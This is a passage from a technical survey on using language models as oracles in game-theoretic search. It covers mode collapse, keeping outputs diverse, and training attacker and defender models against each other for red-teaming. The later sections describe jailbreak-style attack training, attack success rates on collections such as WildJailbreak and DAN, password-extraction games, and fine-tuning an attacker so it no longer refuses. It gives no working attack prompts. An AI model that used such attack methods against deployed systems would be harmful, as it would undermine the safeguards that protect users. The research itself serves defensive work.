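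The programs were fairly sophisticated. The rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and relies most on those that have recently been right. It would have finished between second and third in the competition that supplied many of its opponents. The best Leduc program estimates how often the opponent folds and raises more when folding is likely. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for such classic games, although Gemini still had to combine them into a reply to new opponents. Results in familiar games may therefore overstate how well the method works in unfamiliar ones.

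### What the prompt tells the model about its opponents

Without information about the opponents, the model cannot target their weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the uninformed version's worst loss averaged 614 across five runs. One unlucky run does not explain this, since even the best run lost 412 to one opponent. The uninformed version's average result of 135 was about as good as the informed version's 130 with one attempt, so comparing only average results would hide the difference in worst losses.

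The informed versions differed in whether the model saw source code or summaries, and in how Hennes and colleagues filtered the opponents. One filter kept the five with the most weight in the equilibrium, and another kept only those above a minimum weight. The table shows the worst loss for each combination:

| Oracle and format | No filter | Top five | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, code | 220.9 | 95.8 | 109.5 |
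| One attempt, summaries | 66.7 | 93.5 | 111.0 |
| Refinement, code | 83.2 | 37.7 | 183.2 |
| Refinement, summaries | 31.6 | 185.2 | 137.0 |

Showing five opponents gave a lower worst loss than the minimum-weight filter in three of the four rows. With a perfect oracle, the opponents in the equilibrium would be enough, since the others have no weight in the mixture. But the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the minimum-weight filter left only that opponent in the prompt. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the model then wrote a program that beat this opponent but did badly against others. With five examples, it had to write a more general program. General programs also have an advantage in this test because the 43 outside opponents differ from the ones in the prompt.

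The evidence for this explanation is limited because the results varied a lot between runs, and in the last row the minimum-weight filter did better than the top five. The table shows more clearly that the best filter depends on the format. Summaries worked best without a filter, while source code worked best with the top five.

One reason may be that models use large amounts of code poorly, even when the code fits into the context window. The best rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long, so 20 programs of that length would add nearly 7,000 lines to the prompt, which some current models can accept. But without a filter, both oracles had a far higher worst loss with source code than with the much shorter summaries. Summaries, however, may leave out the detail that a best response would exploit. Hennes and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method can scale to games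 such as Stratego or StarCraft, where even the state of the game is hard to describe in a prompt.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, studied the simpler case of a single opponent whose source code the model can read in full. The two players take turns. On each turn, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the other player's program, writes one in response, and revises it using error messages and scores from test games. The finished program plays without access to the opponent's code. In three small games where both players receive the same payoff, the players quickly found the best joint choice, in one game after a single update.

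The method was much less reliable in a grid world where two players had to collect food together. Some programs came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end, and some programs did not run. Lin and colleagues returned the best pair found during the search, from step 16, instead of the last one. The results show that a model can use another program's code, but they provide no evidence about exploitability because all of these games were cooperative.

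In red-teaming, the opponent is usually a language model, so the attacking oracle has no short program to read. It can see the defender's instructions and past dialogues, but these show only how the defender behaved in the situations they cover. The oracle therefore has to learn about the defender mainly by trying attacks, and the number of attempts matters more.

### How many attempts are enough

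Suppose each attempt finds the winning reply with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that every attempt misses it, and the number of attempts needed to reduce that chance to 5%:

| Chance per attempt | All of 20 miss | All of 300 miss | Attempts for a 5% chance of missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Below 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | 2,995 |
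| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97% | 29,956 |

To have a 95% chance of finding a winning reply, a user needs roughly 3 divided by the chance that a single attempt finds one. If that chance is 1%, the user needs about 300 attempts. Finding nothing in 20 attempts is weak evidence that no winning reply exists, because it happens 82% of the time even when one does. Even 300 attempts would probably miss a reply that the model writes one time in 10,000.

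A PSRO run must find a winning reply in each of many rounds, so small chances of missing it add up. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 95% chance of getting through 20 rounds takes about 600 attempts per round, compared with 300 for a single round. Going from one round to 20 therefore only doubles the attempts needed per round, while making the winning reply ten times rarer multiplies them by about ten.

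The calculation also assumes that the chance of finding the reply is the same against every opponent. Suppose it is 2% against half of the opponents and zero against the rest. The average is still 1%, but 300 attempts now miss the reply about 50% of the time, and further attempts barely help. Similar attempts also add less than the table suggests.

Each candidate also has to be scored. Bachrach and colleagues used 1,000 games per candidate, so scoring 300 candidates the same way takes 300,000 games per round. This is manageable for checkers programs, but in a negotiation or a red-teaming dialogue, where every game takes several calls to a language model, scoring may take more compute than generating the candidates.

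Revising a promising attempt can take far fewer attempts than starting again. Suppose a winning program needs three improvements, and the model makes each one independently with probability 0.1 per attempt. A fresh program contains all three with probability 0.001, so finding one takes 1,000 attempts on average. A search that can find the improvements one at a time and keep each one needs only about 30 on average. Refinement and evolutionary search can both benefit from this, which may explain part of their advantage in Leduc poker.

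The saving depends on whether partial progress raises the score. If a program with two of the three improvements scores no better than one with none, the score gives no basis for keeping it, and the search again needs roughly 1,000 attempts. A search that always keeps the highest scorer can also get stuck on a program that no small change improves, even though a very different program would score higher.

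### Searching against a growing set of opponents

Extra computation can also be used to find harder opponents. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li et al., 2026) tested how much this adds. It treated optimisation as a zero-sum game between programs that solve problems and programs that generate them. One of its tasks is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answer is worse than a reference solution, which the solver is meant to minimise and the generator to maximise.

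Both sides use an evolutionary search with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as their oracle, and each responds to an equilibrium mixture of the other's programs. For comparison, Ke and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a fixed source of problems. The table shows the average gap on separate test problems, so lower is better:

| Test problems | Fixed training problems | Evolving training problems |
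|---|---|---|
| Packing items into bins, same type as the fixed training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Packing items into bins, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Travelling salesman, 501 to 1,000 cities | 3.40% | 1.43% |
| Vehicle routing, large varied set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The improvement was small on problems like those in the fixed training set and much larger on a set that exposed the solver's weaknesses. In one bin-packing run, a generator learned to produce items that seemed easy to pack at first but left awkward gaps later. The next solver accepted slightly worse fits early to avoid those gaps.

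The gain did not come only from extra computation, since the evolving version also did better when both methods had the same running time. In some tests, the opponents mattered more than the model. The evolving version with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat the fixed version with DeepSeek in most test settings. Keeping old opponents also helped, as a variant in which each side responded only to the other's latest program did worse than the full method, though better than training on fixed problems.

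Ke and colleagues also report that estimated exploitability generally fell during training. They measured it with the same type of search that produced the programs, so the estimate would miss any weakness that this search tends to miss. For vehicle routing, the reference solutions come from a time-limited solver and may not be optimal, which adds some error to the payoffs.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow a reply to a single opponent can be. In the game Core War, small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model writes and modifies the programs, and a simulator scores them. When each search had only one opponent to beat, the resulting programs between them defeated or drew with 283 of 294 programs written by humans, but individually they defeated only about 28%. A player who must choose a program before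 knowing the opponent cannot expect anything close to the combined result, because that result depends on picking the right specialist for each opponent.

Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a longer version in which each new program has to defeat all earlier ones in a shared battle. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating unseen human-written programs. This method resembles fictitious play because every earlier program remains an opponent, and each new one changes the set of opponents less than the last. But it does not compute an equilibrium, and fighting several programs at once differs from fighting one drawn at random, so the convergence theorems do not directly apply.

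Small changes to a Core War program can completely change the outcome of a battle, so a search can easily get stuck. To address this, Kumar and colleagues group programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new program competes only with the best existing program in its group, so unusual programs that initially score badly can survive long enough to become the starting point for better ones. The paper reports that this variety improved the search.

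They also tried to reduce the computation needed for scoring. A simple statistical model using only a numerical representation of the source code explained 46% of the variation in how widely the programs succeeded. Such a model could discard weak candidates before the computationally intensive simulations, but at this accuracy it would sometimes discard good ones too.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared a search for a single strong reply with searches that preserve variety. The basic version keeps one program per side and improves it against the other side's current program. A second version looks only for novelty. A third looks for both novelty and performance. It adds a program to its collection if a language model judges the program to be new, and otherwise only if the program outperforms the most similar one already there. In a pursuit game, the basic and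 combined versions both beat strong human-designed strategies, and the combined version performed best overall.

Dharna and colleagues also applied the method to a simple red-teaming game, in which an attacker tries to extract a secret password from a language model with extra defences written in code. The attackers broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the defenders then patched the weaknesses this exposed.

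## Mode collapse in the oracle and in the population

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar kinds, and it can make a search for a winning reply fail much more often. Suppose a model attacks in separate runs, where a run is one fine-tuned copy of the model or one long conversation. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the winning reply in every run, 300 attempts miss it about 5% of the time. Now suppose the model settles on one style of attack early in each run, and this style gives a 2% chance per attempt in half of the runs and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, as in the earlier example with two kinds of opponent, but 300 attempts in a single run miss about 50% of the time because half of the runs can never produce the reply.

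Unequal chances can only raise the miss rate, because the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over different values of p is never below the value at the average p. In this example, the user can recover most of the loss by starting again more often:

| How the 300 attempts are divided | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|
| 1 run of 300 | 50% |
| 2 runs of 150 | 27% |
| 10 runs of 30 | 8% |
| 300 runs of 1 | 5% |

Starting again helps only if the runs differ. If every run settles on the same losing style, all of these plans fail.

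A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to 256 attempts at each of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer, before and after reinforcement learning. The middle column shows the share the model would have solved before reinforcement learning if its chance per attempt had been 10.2% on every problem.

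| Attempts | Untrained model | Equal chances | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 82.1% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 99.9% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 100% | 68.3% |

If every problem had been equally likely to be solved on each attempt, 64 attempts would have solved almost all of them, but the untrained model still failed on 31% of problems after 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the success rate for a single attempt but slightly lowered it for 256 attempts. In PSRO, each new opponent mixture is a new problem for the oracle, so a good average success rate is weak evidence of how the oracle will perform in the hardest round.

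### Why a tuned model repeats itself

Developers usually tune chat models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this preference in *Verbalized Sampling*, using 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the reply to which an untuned base model assigned a higher probability. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, though typical replies may also be clearer, so the ratings may partly reflect real quality.

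Zhang and colleagues then work out the effect on a model tuned to maximize these ratings, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the base model. If raters put weight α on typicality, the tuned model writes a reply with probability proportional to

(base probability)^γ × exp(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Only the first factor distinguishes between equally good replies, and because γ is greater than 1, it makes common replies more common. Suppose γ = 3 and the base model chooses between two equally good replies with probabilities of 99% and 1%. Tuning raises the odds against the second reply from 99:1 to 99³:1, or about 970,000:1. Finding that reply took about 300 attempts before tuning and takes nearly 3 million afterward.

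Mode collapse also has causes other than ratings. Zhang and colleagues had one 70-billion-parameter model continue poems at successive stages of its training, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of outputs. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference tuning, so most of the loss came before preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can instead be more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

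Reinforcement learning narrows a model in a different way. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the observation that the usual reward treats all correct answers alike. Suppose two attacks both beat the current defender, and the attacker writes them with probabilities of 30% and 1%. A training group of eight samples contains, on average, 2.4 copies of the first and 0.08 of the second. Each successful copy gets the same weight, so the first attack receives about 30 times as much reinforcement. Its probability rises, it appears more often in the next group, and the gap widens.

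Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with three correct outputs. Even when all three started equally likely, training concentrated on one of them at random. Once an output's probability falls far below one over the group size, it almost never appears in a group, so it cannot recover. In Zhou's calculation, a group of eight misses a reply with 1% probability 92.3% of the time.

A collapsed attacker can still be an exact best response. If ten attacks all succeed against the current defender, using one of them every time succeeds as often as mixing all ten. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability evenly over all correct outputs gives the best protection if some of them stop working, as can happen when the defender changes. If a new defence blocks any three of the ten attacks, the even mixture still succeeds 70% of the time, while an attacker that uses only one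 attack fails every time if that attack is among the three.

A penalty for drifting from the original model offers limited protection against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal model under such a penalty gives a nonzero probability to every action that had one under the original model, but that probability can be too small to matter. Suppose a winning attack earns 1, all others earn 0, and the original model writes the winner once in a billion attempts. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal model's odds of writing it are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher, but a 95% chance of sampling it still takes about 136,000 attempts. With a strength of 0.05, the optimal model would write it about a third of the time, but training could reach that optimum only after sampling the attack at least once. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level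 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

### How similar the outputs are

The largest measurement of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). It collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between replies by the same model to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Replies by different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Switching models to escape a collapsed run may therefore add less variety than expected.

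As a reference for these numbers, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reference, the similarity of replies that answer the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Neither paper has a human baseline.

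Counting ideas directly also shows strong concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. Replies that offered only one metaphor were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 1.86 ideas. People also often describe time as a river, so the models may be copying human habits, but the rarer replies are equally hard for a best-response oracle to find whatever the cause.

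### Whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the search

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The usual test, used in Zhou's table, compares the trained and untrained models after many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but untrained ones overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

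Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained models' results, a problem that *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises for tasks with numerical answers. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 problems that the untrained model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the untrained model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap, so raising the temperature is not enough to recover the lost answers.

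*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after training and gave the untrained version 64 attempts at each. It solved all 29. With much longer training, however, the model's accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model became able early in training to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number in the same run. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, its success rate with a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

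Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem 1 time in 8, it is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so raising its success rate further adds nothing to the 256-attempt score but still concentrates its outputs. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, the 256-attempt score rose above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. They gave failed answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training shifted probability from the model's usual wrong answers to other answers.

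The clearest case of widening comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A 4-billion-parameter model asked to write programs in an invented language solved none of the problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary training made no progress because every reward was zero. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

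These results fit together fairly well. A model is likely to narrow when rewards are all-or-nothing and training continues on tasks it can already do, while widening seems to require partial credit or a focus on unsolved tasks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) similarly proposes that a model narrows at first and may widen with prolonged training. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance may differ for larger models and for attacks on chatbots.

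In Zhou's results, training lowered the 256-attempt score by 39 percentage points on problems that the untrained model solved less than 10% of the time but could often solve within 256 attempts. This suggests that training would hurt an oracle most when winning replies to a strong opponent are rare. A simple precaution is to keep the untrained model as a second oracle and give it part of the budget.

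### Repetition from round to round

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed chatbot. According to a table by Ma and colleagues, 54.7% of the attacker's outputs asked about stealing and 23.1% about killing, often in nearly the same words. Asking how to steal something may have been a good response to that particular chatbot, but the attacks as a whole were a poor survey of its weaknesses because more than three quarters of them were about one of these two topics.

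In double oracle and PSRO, collapse can happen within a round or across rounds. Collapse within a round means that the oracle's candidates resemble each other. This is harmless if one of them is a best response, since the algorithm needs only one good response per round. Collapse across rounds means that each new member of the population resembles an old one. This can happen even if every round's candidates are varied, because the same kind of candidate may score highest each time.

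A reworded copy of an old strategy earns the same payoff as the original, which is at most the current equilibrium payoff. With exact scores, double oracle therefore finds no improvement and stops, possibly at a point that is not an equilibrium of the full game. With noisy scores or a fixed number of rounds, it keeps adding copies. After 20 rounds, a population might contain 20 attackers of only three distinct kinds. Testing them all against 20 defenders requires 400 payoff estimates, when 60 would have been enough.

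Copies can also distort the training of later strategies. Suppose a population for rock-paper-scissors contains three differently worded versions of rock, one of paper and one of scissors. An equilibrium solver still gives the three versions of rock a combined weight of one third. A solver that weights all strategies equally gives rock 60%, so the oracle returns paper, which the population already has. Likewise, if most attacks in a population are versions of the same one, a defender trained against all of them equally would spend most of its training on that one kind of attack.

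Fine-tuning the oracle in every round can worsen mode collapse if each round starts from the previous round's model, because the oracle can't recover attacks that earlier training has nearly eliminated. Restarting from the original model avoids this but takes more computation.

### Ways to keep the search varied

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five replies with a probability for each, instead of one reply at a time. This prompt increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For the model whose diversity had fallen to 10.8%, it raised diversity to about 30%. A user can also ask only for replies with a stated probability below 10%, which pushes the model towards unusual ones.

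Much of the gain seems to come from asking for a list. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on simple questions with many valid answers and up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities to the list lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% but raised a small Llama model's from 92.4% to 93.8%. A plain list is therefore a reasonable default for an oracle. It also lets the model use its earlier suggestions to avoid repeats.

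Other remedies change the training. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that shifts reinforcement towards correct answers the model rarely writes, which raised the 64-attempt score on one competition benchmark by up to 10 percentage points. Zhou samples the untrained model eight times on each problem. If no answer is correct, training on that problem only keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This raised the 256-attempt score from 68.3% to 73.0% and improved the first-attempt score. Stopping training early is simpler, and Yuan and colleagues found that it recovered much of the loss.

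A curiosity reward adds a bonus for text that differs from what the attacker has written before. The bonus keeps the attacker exploring after it has found an attack that works, but it can also favour a reply with a lower payoff. Suppose novelty is scored from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a weight λ. With λ = 0.1, a familiar attack with a payoff of 0.80 and novelty of 0.1 scores 0.81, while a new one with a payoff of 0.75 and novelty of 0.9 scores 0.84 and is chosen. Because the bonus is always between 0 and λ, a perfect search for the highest combined score loses at most λ in payoff and so returns a λ-best response. By the earlier bound, double oracle with such replies ends with an exploitability of at most 2λ, and lowering λ over the rounds reduces this limit.

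A quality-diversity archive avoids combining the two scores. As in the Core War experiment, new candidates compete only within their own group, or cell, which the user might define by topic and tactic. Ten topics and ten tactics give 100 cells, and an attacker that wrote only about stealing and killing could fill at most 20 of them. An archive encourages variety only along the dimensions the user chooses, so an attack that depends on the language of the prompt, for example, may get no cell of its own.

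PSRO can include a diversity term in the score that each new policy is trained to maximize. Such terms differ in what they compare:

- **Behaviour:** how differently the new policy acts in the same situations, such as the replies it gives to the same prompts.
- **Payoffs:** how much its results against known opponents differ from those of existing policies. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an early version, which tries to enlarge the "gamescape", the range of payoffs that the population covers.
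- **Policy space:** how far the new policy is from every mixture of existing ones. A policy that only combines old behaviours in new proportions earns no bonus.

The user can also vary the opponent instead of rewarding variety. A different opponent may have a different best response, so the oracle can return a new response even without a bonus. Bighashdel and colleagues describe solvers that do this by mixing the restricted equilibrium with a uniform distribution, including earlier training targets, or stopping before reaching the equilibrium. Ma and colleagues combine a diversity measure with a population of attackers and defenders.

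### When diversity lowers exploitability

Diversity has one guaranteed benefit, which follows from the earlier result by Waugh and colleagues. If the opponent may use every strategy in the full game, adding strategies to a player's population cannot lower the highest payoff the player can guarantee by mixing them. A policy-space bonus fits this result best, because a strategy equivalent to a mixture of old ones cannot raise that payoff.

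However, the restricted equilibrium may not be the mixture with the best worst case, because it accounts only for opponent strategies found so far. In the earlier three-strategy example, exploitability rose from 2 to 4 even though both players had gained a strategy. To get the guaranteed benefit, the user has to choose the mixture by its worst case against all opponent strategies in the full game, as anytime double oracle does, which again requires a good oracle for the opponent.

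Differences in wording may bring no benefit at all. Suppose a defender can use one of two filters. Filter 1 blocks questions about theft, and filter 2 blocks requests disguised as role-play. The entries show the attacker's payoff, which is the defender's loss:

| Attack | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft question, first wording | 0 | 1 |
| Theft question, second wording | 0 | 1 |
| Role-play request | 1 | 0 |
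| Meaningless text | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker's population contains only theft questions, the defender always uses filter 1 and no attack succeeds. Exploitability is 1, because the attacker could switch to role-play and succeed every time. Adding 100 more wordings of the theft question makes the texts more varied, but they all have the same payoffs, so exploitability stays at 1. If the population also includes a single role-play request, both players mix equally between their two options and exploitability falls to 0.

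The same problem may have occurred with the poetry prompts in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the outputs spread. But the effective number of distinct ideas, which is the equivalent number of equally common ideas, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that increase could be due to chance. A diversity score based on text similarity could therefore improve greatly while the attacker finds few new kinds of attack.

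Comparing payoffs instead of words solves only part of the problem. Meaningless text has different payoffs from the theft questions, so a payoff-based bonus would reward it, although it never succeeds and leaves exploitability at 1. Different attacks can also have the same payoffs. If the defender has so far used only filter 2, role-play and meaningless text both earn 0. A program that removes duplicates by payoff might then discard the role-play request, which the attacker will need once the defender adopts filter 1.

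## Training attacker and defender models against each other

A new defence can change which attacks work, so an attacker trained against one fixed defender learns little beyond how to beat that defender. Several groups therefore train both sides. GRTS (Gamified Red Teaming Solver) runs PSRO with a population of language models on each side. Self-RedTeam trains one model in both roles at once, and MAGIC trains two separate models in turns. All three come with a theoretical claim about equilibrium, but in practice each best response is whatever a limited run of reinforcement learning produces.

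### PSRO with whole models as strategies

Ma and colleagues built GRTS from models with 3 billion parameters. The attacker starts from a version they had fine-tuned on adversarial conversations, and the defender starts from an ordinary chat model. A third model, the judge, scores each reply's toxicity, with positive scores for harmful replies and negative scores for safe ones. Each game is a three-round dialogue in which the first prompt comes from a human-written dataset and the attacker writes the other two. Each iteration follows the steps of PSRO. The new attacker always starts from the fine-tuned model, and its reward is the toxicity score plus a diversity bonus. The new defender receives the opposite reward.

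Training one new model takes about 20,000 dialogues, so 15 iterations, each training an attacker and a defender, take about 600,000. Each new attacker starts from the same initial model, so it does not inherit mode collapse from earlier attackers.

Over these 15 iterations, the attack success rate of the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%. In the later rounds of the dialogue, the final attackers still succeeded against the final defenders about 10% of the time. Ma and colleagues also matched GRTS models with models trained against a single fixed opponent:

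| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained against that attacker only | −9.65 |
| GRTS | Trained against the starting attacker only | +7.43 |
| Trained against the starting defender only | Starting model | +10.02 |
| Trained against the starting defender only | GRTS | −6.90 |

The defender in the first two rows looked safe against the attacker it had trained with but failed against a different one. Each of these specialists had about as much training as a single GRTS model, so the difference probably comes mainly from the variety of opponents.

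The reported exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, which is small compared with the toxicity scores in the table. The paper defines its approximate equilibrium using only mixtures of models in the population, and its supplement computes exploitability from the payoff table of those models. A low value therefore means that no model in the population does much better than the current mixture. It does not bound what a new attacker could gain. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an oracle that never finds paper can reach an exploitability of 0 by the same measure.

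The value of 0.8 also makes it unclear which mixture Ma and colleagues measured. An exact equilibrium of the restricted game would have an exploitability of 0 against the models in that game. The supplement's pseudocode uses a uniform mixture, which could explain a higher value. Another passage describes exploitability relative to the oracle, which would compare the mixture with newly trained replies. That would be a better test, but it would still miss any attack that training did not find.

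The spread of payoffs first grew and then shrank during training. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models of middling strength beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. But payoffs can also vary widely because some models are stronger than others.

### The convergence claim for GRTS

Ma and colleagues also claim that GRTS converges to an approximate equilibrium. They treat it as generalised weakened fictitious play, which allows errors in the replies as long as they shrink to zero. The only such error in their proof comes from the diversity bonus, because they define each new model as the one with the highest payoff plus bonus among all possible models. They assume that the weight of the bonus tends to zero.

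Reinforcement learning on 20,000 dialogues may not find the best possible model, and the proof has no term for the shortfall. If training falls short by 0.5 in every iteration, the error never drops below 0.5, however small the bonus becomes.

The bonus may not vanish either. It adds up the distances between all pairs of models, so a new model's contribution can grow in proportion to the population. After t iterations, its weight must shrink faster than 1/t for the bonus to vanish, but the proof only requires the weight to tend to zero.

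The proof also uses a different update from the algorithm. It moves each side's strategy a small step towards the new reply, whereas the solver in GRTS recomputes the whole mixture from the payoff table, as in double oracle. The earlier bound of 2ε for double oracle matches GRTS more closely, but it requires a known ε for the training step.

### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as an attack and then answers it as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. The WildGuard classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite of the defender's score, plus or minus points for format and for preserving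 the intent of the original request.

Training updates the same parameters for the attacker and defender roles, although their rewards conflict. Liu and colleagues found it important to normalise the rewards separately for each role. A typical run took two to four hours on four GPUs, far less than training two populations of models would take.

Neither Self-RedTeam nor MAGIC keeps a population of earlier opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, responding only to the latest opponent leads to an endless cycle. Cycling is less of a problem in a one-round red-teaming game because the defender sees the prompt before replying. A defender with the best reply to every prompt would not need to mix strategies. But training mainly improves replies to the current attacker's prompts. Replies to older attacks can get worse, and keeping old attackers in the training mixture would help prevent this.

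Training the attacker and defender together greatly reduced mode collapse in the attacker. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 tactics. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 29.8%. The self-play attacks were as varied as an even spread over 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone. When the attackers rewrote only harmless requests, the gap narrowed to about 4.9 against 3.3.

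Self-play seems mainly to have preserved variety the model already had. Measured by semantic similarity, the self-play attacker's prompts were only about 4% more diverse than those of the same model before training. This comparison used a version of Llama that other researchers had modified not to refuse requests, so it does not show how well an ordinary chat model would explore.

Self-RedTeam also made the defenders safer. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. Compliance with harmless requests written to look suspicious fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. To separate the effect of self-play from that of safety training in general, Liu and colleagues trained other defenders on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows attack success rates on three collections of disguised requests. Both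 methods included the same extra training on ordinary conversations.

| Model | WildJailbreak: fixed | WildJailbreak: self-play | HarmBench: fixed | HarmBench: self-play | DAN: fixed | DAN: self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
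| Llama, 8 billion | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped every model on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the original requests for training. It made little difference on HarmBench and improved no model on DAN, so the benefit of an adapting attacker was clearest on attacks related to the training material. Self-play also added 50% more training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

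Attacks from outside the training game remained effective. X-Teaming, a system that plans attacks over several turns, succeeded on 76% of harmful requests against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% against the trained one. Liu and colleagues tested 50 requests, so the difference is five requests and could be due to chance. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 88% to 80% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 62% for the smallest model. For two automated single-turn attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model, training reduced the success rates from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only one prompt per game, which may be why the training offered less protection against longer conversations.

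### An attacker that refuses to attack

A defender looks safer than it is when the attacker refuses to write attacks. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama chat model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they fine-tuned MAGIC's attacker before the game began. The training examples came from 8,800 existing attack prompts covering 20 kinds of rewriting, with explanations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The examples also included 20,000 harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. The game then alternates between training the attacker against a frozen defender and training the defender against a frozen attacker.

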